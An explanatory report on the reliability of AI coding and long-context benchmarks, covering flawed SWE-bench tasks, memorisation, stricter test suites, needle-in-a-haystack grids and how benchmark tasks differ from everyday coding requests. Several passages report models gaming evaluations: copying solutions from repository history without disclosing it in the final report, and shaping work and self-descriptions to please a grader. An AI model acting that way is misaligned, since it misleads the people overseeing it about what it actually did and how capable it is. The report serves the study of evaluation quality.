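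GPT-5.2's information about `edit_only` apparently came from Django's release notes, not from the benchmark. Model developers can remove copies of SWE-bench from their training data, but they can hardly remove Django's documentation without making the model worse at helping Django users. Any benchmark built from a popular project's history has this problem.

### How a model can score 95%

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Anthropic reports 95% for Claude Fable 5, an average of 475 tasks passed. Even if Fable 5 passed all 418 of the other tasks, it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones on average, or about 70%.

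One possible explanation is that the model remembers the original fix. If so, it also knows the names and extra features the tests require, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

A model that follows the project's naming habits might also guess the required name, because the pylint tests import a function called `get_visibility` from the same file as `get_annotation`. It could notice related faults near the one in the description and fix those too. Newer models may be better at this than o3 was.

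The reviewers may also have flagged some tasks wrongly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the share of faulty tasks lower, at 5% to 10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. Even with only 25 faulty tasks, the highest fair score would be 95%, and Fable 5 would have had to solve every sound task to reach it. That is a lot to expect of any model, so reviewer errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Task-level data could help separate these explanations. If Fable 5 passed mainly the tasks whose hidden requirements follow from the surrounding code, good guessing is the more likely explanation. If it also passed tasks that require arbitrary names, memory is more likely. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Anthropic's card gives only the overall score. Until both sets of task-level data are public, the 95% is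 better evidence that the benchmark has little room left to measure progress than that Fable 5 can fix 19 out of 20 bugs.

### Anthropic's memorisation checks

The Claude Mythos Preview card describes the memorisation checks that the Fable 5 card cites. In it, Anthropic acknowledges signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. In one task, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human-written one and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

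To find such cases, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every submission with the human fix and estimate the probability of memorisation. It looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches existed, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for copied comments. If either method flagged any attempt by any tested model, Anthropic treated the task as suspect for all of them.

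Anthropic then removed the suspect tasks and recalculated the scores at every possible probability cutoff. A cutoff of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The lead remained substantial at every other cutoff. The model had also improved on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the model's gains, and it uses this conclusion to justify continuing to report the scores.

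The checks support a claim about the difference between two models, but they don't establish that Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified is accurate. As the cutoff rose and suspect tasks returned to the set, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. Anthropic noted that this pattern would be consistent with a model having memorised some of the harder tasks. The method is also best at finding copied text, so it would find little evidence if a model had memorised only the name `edit_only` and generated the rest.

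When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to its SWE-bench Pro score saying that labs had found evidence of memorisation. Ganhotra objects that the companies keep publishing their headline numbers even though they know enough to put warnings beside them.

### SWE-bench Pro and its retraction

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, introduced SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks in public, held-out and commercial parts, according to the software company Tessl. The 731 public tasks use Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, and their solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files. These tasks come from projects with strict copyleft licences, which require people who distribute altered versions to share the code on the same terms. Scale AI hoped such licences would keep the code out of commercial training data. It also added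 a list of requirements to each task description, including details of the human fix, to specify what the tests would check.

OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro on February 23, 2026, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. When it tested whether models had memorized the tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also tracks models' results on the benchmark, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes.

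*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, objected to OpenAI's recommendation a day after it was made. Its author audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was supposed to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

The post also describes a test that requires wrong behaviour. An operator in the flipt project should return true when a value is absent from a list, but its first version did the opposite. The project later fixed this, but SWE-bench Pro kept the original tests. One of them passes only if the operator returns false for the value 3 and a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so correct code fails.

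Meanwhile, the best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited all 731 tasks and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task. The table shows the results of both reviews. Its last two rows are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

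| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Broken mainly because of weak tests | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
| Broken for other reasons | about 170 | about 180 |
| Score of a model that failed only the tasks in the row above | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The engineers found many more weak tests, but the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks are unfair to a correct solution. Claude Mythos 5 has the best score, 80.3%, which is higher than either figure in the last row, so it must have passed at least 26 of the unfair tasks by the first count, or 36 by the second. The true number of broken tasks may be larger, since neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

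OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation four and a half months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to July 8, 2026.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a different test, since its GPT-5.5 had scored about 21 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro. But the LessWrong audit had already reported similar faults in February. A commenter on that post, who had audited the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

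Scale AI does not appear to have published a response. The Decoder's article on the retraction contains no comment from the company. The LessWrong commenter also reported the problems through the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

### Checking the passes again

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some submissions were wrong even though they passed all of the developers' tests. Of the submissions identified as certainly wrong, 36.4% failed because the model had made faulty changes beyond those in the human fix. In other cases, vague issue descriptions had misled the models.

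Yu and colleagues built a system that writes stronger tests. GPT-5 first writes tests for the code around the human fix and tries not to require the same implementation. It then writes deliberately faulty fixes that pass the original tests, and adds tests that catch them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 passing submissions from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025.

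The stronger tests rejected 2,184 submissions, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and the average agent lost 14.6 percentage points. The researchers examined 100 rejected submissions by hand. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

These figures depend heavily on the new tests. An earlier system, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same submissions, less than 1%. Yu and colleagues found that their own tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too closely tied to the human fix, and they corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks instead gives 1,683 rejected submissions, or 15.2%, and an average loss of 11.2 points.

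A stronger test can also be unfair. The new test for django-10973 tries non-text passwords, which is sensible for a database program. But the researchers summarise the issue as a request to change how Django starts the program and passes the password, with no mention of numeric passwords. Engineers could disagree about whether the missing conversion to text is a bug or the test checks for something nobody requested.

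Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated both kinds of grading error on SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that it drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI model judge whether each submission really solved the problem. The hidden tests had rejected 24% of the correct submissions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. If a model truly solves a share s of the tasks, its reported score would then be

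0.76s + 0.085(1 − s)

A model that solved 40% of the tasks would score 35.5%, and one that solved 80% would score 62.5%. The better model would still rank first, but its lead would shrink from 40 points to 27. A perfect model would score 76%, close to the limits that follow from OpenAI's audit. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so these error rates cannot apply to every model across the whole benchmark. The estimate also relies on a small sample and an AI judge, and it comes from a company with a product to promote. On DeepSWE itself, the same judge put the two error rates at 1.1% and 0.3%.

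### Answers left in the repository

A model can also pass by finding the answer during the test, because the repository's change history may still contain the later human fix. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified. Cursor took similar precautions, which caused the 14-point fall in Claude Opus 4.8's SWE-bench Pro score described earlier.

In mid-June 2026 the analysis firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, because some models had copied solutions from the change history. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so copying may explain only part of the change, but one faulty benchmark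 still affected which model ranked higher.

The Fable 5 card gives an example from the training of Mythos 5. A repository's history happened to contain the finished solution to the task, and no rule forbade the model from consulting it. The model used the solution, justified this as ordinary engineering, and did not mention the source in its final report. Anthropic treats this as reward hacking, which means getting a high grade in a way the designers did not intend. Programmers often consult a project's history, but in real work it does not contain the solution to a problem nobody has solved yet.

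### Code written for the grader

Developers train coding models partly by rewarding them when their work passes tests or another model's review. This may teach a model to produce work that earns a good grade rather than the result the user wants. Yu and colleagues suggest this training helps explain the incomplete fixes they found, although they did not study how the agents were trained.

Anthropic looked for a related effect, grader awareness, described in section 6.4.2 of the Fable 5 card. The company studied a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final one. A model might not mention a grader in its visible reasoning, so the researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. These descriptions can be false, so the researchers compared the tool's results with a second measure of internal activity, which broadly agreed.

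They found that the model often represented its work as something a grader would judge, but almost never said so. Most of this awareness was passive, but in some cases the model seemed to choose actions to satisfy the grader. Nearly all of those cases came from coding exercises that Anthropic had already classed as easier to exploit, and grader awareness in such exercises grew during training.

To see whether grader awareness affected behaviour, the researchers weakened the internal signals associated with it. The model then earned lower rewards, and it less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. The content of its solutions mostly stayed the same, although the researchers did not measure this precisely. They also found little grader awareness in records of Anthropic's staff using the model for real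 work.

This is mildly reassuring for coding scores. Hidden tests don't measure the habits that changed, so grader awareness of this sort would hardly affect a SWE-bench result. It matters more when an AI judge reads the code or the model's summary, because a model could earn a better grade through presentation. Anthropic did not test how grader awareness affects benchmark scores, and it did not rule out that exploiting graders in training makes a model more likely to do so elsewhere.

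### Fresh and private tasks

The most direct protection against contamination is to use tasks whose answers have never been public. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects and never submitted to them. According to Epoch AI, its hand-written checks look at what the program does rather than how the model built it. Some of these checks still rejected the overly thorough Fable 5.1 solutions mentioned earlier.

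*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tests the graders as well as the models. Engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 projects. Each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and none to the untouched code. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to classify other submissions correctly, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and attempts to fool it. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the scores probably understate how well the models would do on typical requests of this kind.

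Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* takes another approach to strict tests. An AI agent follows instructions from experts to write tests that suit each submitted solution, so the task description does not have to specify the names to use in the code. Snorkel AI contrasts this with a SWE-bench Pro description that has about 6,000 characters and some 39 code symbols, a request few colleagues would write. However, whether a pass in *Senior SWE-Bench* is valid depends partly on the AI agent, which can make mistakes.

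Private company code is even less likely to be in a model's training data. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code that the firm licensed from businesses, with tasks such as calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, 38.8%. Each configuration attempted each task eight times, but there are only ten tasks, so a model that went from always failing one task to always solving it would score ten percentage points higher.

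A new version of a benchmark can also reveal differences between models that the older one hid. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced version 1.1 with larger tasks from more projects and stricter grading. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, so the gap between them grew from 7 points to 19. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell even more, from 50.0% to 23.9%. Because the tasks and the grading changed together, we can't tell from these drops how much familiarity with the old version had raised the earlier scores.

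Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check. Outsiders found the fault in the flipt task because they could read its tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark on which the company reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5. Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including those from internal tests, come with an audit trail showing what reviewers found and removed, what unstated requirements the tests impose, and how the makers limited leaks. Developers would also report a separate score for any part of a benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Pigott compromises by publishing 24 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, with their graders and results, and keeping the other 76 private.

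## Needle-in-a-haystack and other long-context tests

A coding agent can draw on its training and on its context window, which holds the request, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. Developers therefore test how well a model uses a long input, and their model cards often report the results alongside the coding scores. The best-known of these tests, needle in a haystack, requires much less than keeping track of a large codebase, so a near-perfect result doesn't show that a model can do that.

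### The original grid

Greg Kamradt published the *Needle In A Haystack* test in 2023, along with the code for running it. The tester places an unrelated statement (the needle) somewhere in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model about that statement. The tester repeats the question with the needle at other depths and in texts of other lengths, and records the results in a grid.

Kamradt's haystack consisted of Paul Graham's essays about startups. The needle was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the question was "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" The essays don't contain the answer, so a model that mentions the sandwich and the park has almost certainly found the needle.

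On November 8, 2023, Kamradt tested OpenAI's GPT-4 at every combination of 15 needle depths and 15 text lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Kamradt reported in the slides *LLM Context Length Testing* that GPT-4 began to miss needles placed 10% to 50% of the way down long texts. Two weeks later, Kamradt tested Claude 2.1 at 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell as the text grew longer.

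Another language model grades each answer. GPT-4, for example, graded Claude's answers. Cells in the grid can have values between 0% and 100%, such as 40% or 65%. The reported recall is the average over the whole grid or over the cells for one text length.

This average depends on where the tester puts the needle. In the Claude grid, 20 of the 35 depths were in the first or last tenth of the text. A model that always found needles there but found only half of those in between would average 79% on this grid, compared with 60% if the needles were spread evenly.

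### How one added sentence changed the score

Claude 2.1 scored 27% on Kamradt's test. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* reports that the model often replied that the essays did not give a definitive answer. Anthropic had trained it not to make claims that a document does not support, and it seemed to avoid answers that relied on a single sentence unrelated to the rest of the text.

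Anthropic saw the same reluctance when it hid a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" in a US spending bill. Claude noticed the sentence but hesitated to treat the holiday as real. Anthropic also asked what Graham did a few hours before Yahoo announced that it was buying his company, a detail that was already in his essays. Claude answered correctly wherever that essay appeared in the text.

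Anthropic then started Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and let the model continue. The score on Kamradt's test rose from 27% to 98%. The model and the haystack were the same, so most of the original failures occurred because the model declined to answer, not because it could not find the sentence.

A user might prefer the cautious behaviour, since a model that points out an unrelated sentence in a contract is more useful than one that repeats it as fact. On the Yahoo question, which used ordinary material, Anthropic reports 90% to 95% accuracy with the new opening. It calls this an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the model already answered correctly at every position.

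### The results in the June 2024 addendum

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it published an addendum comparing five models on its own version of the test, which used a modified prompt.

| Model | Average recall, all lengths | Recall at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4% | 91.4% |
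| Claude 2.1 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The top two models are 0.3 points apart in overall recall, but 26 points apart on the internal coding test in the same addendum. No model could have beaten Claude 3 Opus by that much on recall, because Opus was only 0.6 points below the maximum score.

At 200,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 0.3% of the needles and Opus missed 1.7%. The relative difference is large, but the addendum omits the number of questions. If there were 300 at that length, Sonnet would have missed one and Opus five, a difference that could easily be chance. As models approach a perfect score, testers need far more questions to distinguish them.

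The test did separate the weaker models, but it was a poor guide to which would help more with code. At 200,000 tokens, Claude 2.1 beat both Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, although it was the oldest of the three. But when raters chatted with the models about coding, they chose Sonnet over Claude 3 Opus 45% of the time, Haiku over Opus 41% of the time, and Claude 2.1 over Opus only 33% of the time.

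### Recalling a constant and finding every caller

Suppose an online shop's code contains the line `TAX_RATE = 0.2` once. Asking a model for the tax rate is then a needle-in-a-haystack question. The model only has to find one line that shares its wording with the question and resembles nothing else in the code.

Suppose a developer asks the model to change the function `get_price` so that it returns prices without tax. Fourteen places in the code call the function. The checkout page has to start adding tax itself, and a page for business customers has to stop subtracting it. Twelve callers use the name `get_price`, one uses the alias `price_of`, and one picks the function from a table while the program is running.

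To make this change, the model has to find all 14 callers without knowing in advance how many there are, follow the two indirect routes, and work out what each caller needs. If it found only 13, its average recall score would be 93%, but some customers would see a wrong price.

Small chances of error add up, as they do over the steps of a long task. If the model had an independent 97% chance of finding each caller, it would find all fourteen only 65% of the time, and it could still choose the wrong way to update them.

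### What the harder tests add

Kamradt's code later gained an option to hide several needles. In one example, three sentences each name one of the best pizza toppings, and the model has to list all three. LangChain's *Multi Needle in a Haystack* used this approach to test GPT-4 in 2024. GPT-4 consistently found needles near the end of the text and missed those near the beginning.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from Nvidia, also uses several needles and adds tracing and counting tasks. In a tracing task, the text might set X to 12345, set Y to X many pages later, and then set Z to Y. The model has to name every variable that holds 12345, much as it would have to follow `price_of` back to `get_price`. In a counting task, it has to report the most common words, so it can't answer from one passage. All the models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but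 only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the wording that the question and the needle usually share. In one example, the text says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most other models fell to less than half of their short-text scores. Bug reports are often difficult in the same way. A customer complains that the shop shows yesterday's stock levels, but the faulty code may contain only a setting for how long to keep stored data.

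MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar items apart in a long conversation. The user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about tapirs, and gets a different answer each time. The model must then reproduce a particular answer, such as the second poem. The hardest common version contains the request eight times. A programmer faces a similar problem when a codebase has eight functions called `validate` and only one handles the relevant form.

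MRCR results depend strongly on input length. R&D World reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about as well at 128,000 tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 did at a million (76%), but Gemini scored 26.3% at a million. Knowing that a model accepts a million tokens therefore gives little idea of how well it uses them. R&D World also warns that older MRCR scores can't be compared directly with newer ones, because Google moved to the harder eight-item version.

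### A small GraphWalks problem

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, fills the context window with a list of links between items. The items have random names made of digits and letters, so the model cannot guess the answer from general knowledge. The real lists are very long, but a tiny one could have seven links:

a1 → b2, a1 → c3, b2 → d4, c3 → d4, c3 → e5, e5 → a1, f6 → c3

One kind of question asks for a breadth-first search (BFS), which explores the links one level at a time. Suppose a1 links to b2 and c3, b2 links to d4, and c3 links to d4 and e5. If the question asks which items are exactly two links from a1, the answer is d4 and e5. The model has to find the items at the first level before it can look for those at the second.

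In the other kind of task, the model must find an item's parents, meaning the items that link directly to it. The parents of c3 are a1 and f6. If the items were functions and the links were calls, this would be finding every function that calls `get_price`. But GraphWalks writes out every link in the same form, while real code can hide a call behind an alias or a lookup table.

The score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the model listed:

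F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model answers d4, e5 and f6, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. If it lists everything up to two links away, b2, c3, d4 and e5, its precision is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.67. Anthropic therefore clarified in the instructions that the question asks only for items exactly two links away. It also changed a rule that gave models zero for correctly answering that no items matched.

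Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card gives results for two subsets, one with problems of up to 256,000 tokens and the other up to a million.

| Model | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% | 99.96% | 97.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7% | 74.3% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% | 90.1% | 58.5% |

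Every model did worse on the longer problems, but by very different amounts. On parents questions, Mythos 5 lost 2.5 points, Opus 4.8 lost 16 and GPT-5.5 lost nearly 32. The Claude models now score almost the same on the shorter parents problems. Mythos 5 missed one item in each of four trials and none in the fifth.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less reliable because Anthropic copied GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI, which may not have made the same changes to the instructions and scoring. Customers also can't reproduce the results for the longer subset through Anthropic's public service, because some of the problems exceed its million-token limit.

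### Why the newest cards dropped these tests

The long-context section of Anthropic's model cards has changed several times in 2026. The Opus 4.6 card used both MRCR and GraphWalks. In April, Boris Cherny of Anthropic (posting as bcherny) said the company was phasing out MRCR. He argued that MRCR uses distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long inputs, and that GraphWalks is a better sign of applied reasoning. Anthropic had kept MRCR in the Opus 4.7 card for "scientific honesty", since that model's score had fallen sharply.

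Distractors also occur in real code. Large codebases contain old copies, test versions and functions with nearly the same name, and an agent can edit the wrong one. Anthropic has a reasonable case for preferring GraphWalks, but MRCR is still relevant to code.

Cherny expected future cards to keep GraphWalks, but Anthropic had dropped it from the long-context section by July. The Claude Opus 5 card and the September card for Fable 5.1 report only ProgramBench in that section. In each of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, the agent receives a finished program and its documentation. It can run the program but cannot read its code. It has to write a new codebase that behaves the same way, without the internet or tools for recovering the original code. The programs range from small command-line utilities to large systems such as the database SQLite. More than 247,000 hidden tests compare the copies with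 the originals.

Anthropic leaves out 34 tasks in which the original program failed more than 10% of the tests. It reports that on the other 166, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, Fable 5 86.3% and Opus 5 85.4%. These percentages are shares of tests passed, so they don't show how many programs each model fully rebuilt.

Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because the work can fill up to the full million-token window and resembles practical uses. It is closer to programming than a list of random links, but the score also depends on designing software, testing it and knowing the programming language. Anthropic gives no results by context length, so readers can't tell how much worse the models get as the window fills. The agent also reads mostly code it has just written, whereas a developer's agent usually has to understand other people's code.

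### Long inputs made of code

The first SWE-bench experiments tested the effect of extra code more directly. A keyword search chose the files given to the model. When Jimenez and colleagues raised the limit on this code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the search included more of the files that needed changes, but the share of tasks Claude 2 solved fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

Claude 2 solved more tasks when researchers removed irrelevant code. It solved 4.8% when they gave it the complete files that the human fix had changed, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the changed lines and a few lines around them. The shorter version also showed the model where to make the change, so not all of the gain came from the length.

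*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Romani and colleagues, 2025) tested models on longer inputs using real issues from open-source projects. The models had to answer questions about code and fix bugs, with varying amounts of code in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 29% to 3% as the prompt grew. Its model family had 99.7% needle recall at 200,000 tokens, but that ability to find an odd sentence did not carry over to repairing code in a long prompt.

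All these models are old, and current ones handle long inputs much better. The experiments also gave the model one large prompt, whereas an agent can choose what to read. The experiments are good evidence that irrelevant code can hurt performance, but they don't show how much it affects a current agent.

### Searching, summarising and dividing the work

At about ten tokens per line, the average SWE-bench repository comes to 4.4 million tokens, more than four times the largest context window in the Anthropic cards. An agent therefore has to search the repository even if it handles long inputs well.

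Search also makes some long-context skills less important. In the invented shop, a search for `get_price` lists all twelve direct callers, no matter how much code surrounds them. It also finds the line that introduces the alias `price_of`, but the agent has to notice the alias and search for that too. An agent that could save a GraphWalks list to a file could answer the question with a short program instead of following the links itself. However, search works only if the agent knows what to look for. In the stock-level example, searching for the words in the customer's complaint might find nothing.

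During a long session, the agent's own work also fills the window. If each step adds 3,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after about 67 steps and a million-token window after about 333. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a single FrontierSWE task. Performance can decline before the window is full. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window to Anthropic's flagship*, researchers call this decline "context rot", and one of Anthropic's remedies is compaction, which automatically summarises older material.

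In a web research test, Anthropic set Mythos 5 to compact its context at 200,000 tokens, even though the model had a million-token window. It could use up to ten million tokens in total and scored 88.0%.

A summary can leave out a detail that matters later. In the shop, the agent might read early on that the warehouse's export file relies on prices with tax. If the summary records only that the agent has updated the checkout and the invoices, the agent may finish without returning to the export, leaving a fault in the final code.

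Agents can reduce this risk by writing notes to files, which survive compaction. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 is better than its predecessor at keeping such notes over several sessions. It also reports that access to saved notes improved Fable 5's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This result shows that models differ in how well they use notes, but working on a codebase requires different notes from playing a card game.

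The July results on ProgramBench are more relevant. Anthropic ran each task in five episodes. The agent started each one with an empty context of up to a million tokens and continued from the codebase it had built so far. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first episode and 93% after the fifth. Opus 4.8 went from 80% to 90%, and Mythos 5 from 84% to 93%. The models could therefore make progress by reading the code, without remembering how they had written it. But the extra episodes also gave them up to five times as many tokens, so the test doesn't show whether starting with a fresh context was better than continuing in a longer session would have been.

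Dividing the work among several agents also gets around the limit, since each has its own window. In June, a team of five Mythos 5 agents passed 7.9 points more of the ProgramBench tests than a single agent and reached 60% about three times as fast, but used more tokens in total. On the web research test, a setup that created a new helper for every subtask was less efficient than setups that kept the same helpers. Anthropic thinks this is because each new helper had to rebuild its understanding of the problem.

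### Do the scores predict work in a large codebase?

No published study appears to have correlated long-context scores with agentic coding scores across a large set of models. The model cards allow a few small comparisons, but the results conflict.

MRCR gives a striking case against a close link. All Things How lists results for two successive Claude models.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
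| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| MRCR, eight items, 256K | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| MRCR, eight items, 1M | 78.3% | 32.2% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 83.7% | 79.3% |

Opus 4.7 was much worse than Opus 4.6 at telling similar items apart in a long text, which MRCR tests, but clearly better at fixing bugs. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, suggests that Opus 4.6 owed its MRCR score to a very large reasoning allowance, which Opus 4.7 does not support. If so, the drop reflects how long the models could reason more than how well they read. Either way, a buyer who used MRCR to choose between them for coding would have picked the model with the lower coding scores.

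GraphWalks scores fit the coding results better. The table compares scores on the longest BFS problems with scores on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.7's BFS score comes from Mowshowitz.

| Model | GraphWalks BFS, up to 1M | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.4% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 58.6% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but four models are too few to establish much. Even if the two abilities were unrelated, the orders would match once in 24 times. More importantly, stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. The three Claude models also rank in this order on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (99.8%, 96.7% and 69.3%), whose problems are only a few lines long. The match between GraphWalks and SWE-bench Pro may therefore reflect general ability rather than skill with long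 inputs.

SWE-bench may also be poorly suited to showing an effect. An agent that finds the right files quickly can fix many of the benchmark's bugs without nearing the limit of its context window, so a weakness at a million tokens would rarely matter. Longer tasks might expose that weakness. Opus 4.7's BrowseComp score, from a test that allowed up to ten million tokens, fell by 4.4 points while its bug-fixing scores rose, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the fall to weaker long-context performance.

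A direct experiment would give one agent the same large coding tasks under several conditions. Researchers could limit its context window to 100,000, 300,000 or a million tokens, switch compaction on and off, and add irrelevant files before it starts. If the success rate barely changed, buyers could ignore long-context scores when choosing a coding agent. If it fell, the researchers could check whether the models with the best GraphWalks scores had the smallest drops.

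## How benchmark tasks differ from everyday software work

An agent that handles a large codebase well and passes only sound tests may still do worse on everyday work than on a benchmark, because people rarely assign work in the form of benchmark tasks.

### What SWE-bench Verified contains

SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from 12 Python projects, but Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that Django supplies nearly half of them and the five largest projects more than 80%. The five smallest supply about 8%. If Django supplied exactly half, a model that fixed 90% of the Django bugs and 60% of the others would score 75%. A company whose software resembles the other projects should expect a rate closer to 60%.

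Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Most of the tasks are also small. The engineers who screened the benchmark estimated how long each fix would take an experienced programmer who knew the project.

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
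|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

A model could therefore score 91% without solving any tasks from the two groups of longer tasks. The time estimates may be too low. When METR gave engineers four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, although Brand and Denain don't know how familiar they were with the projects.

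The selection rules favour small tasks. They require a merged pull request that includes new tests, which is often a fix for one isolated bug. Human screeners then removed issues with unclear descriptions. Half of the remaining issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects by themselves. Epoch AI, which published their analysis, has since labelled the benchmark "Flawed".

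### What people ask agents to do

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. They used a language model to sort the contents of each into categories, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug. Of the real requests, 88% contained only the problem, or the problem with minor context such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions.

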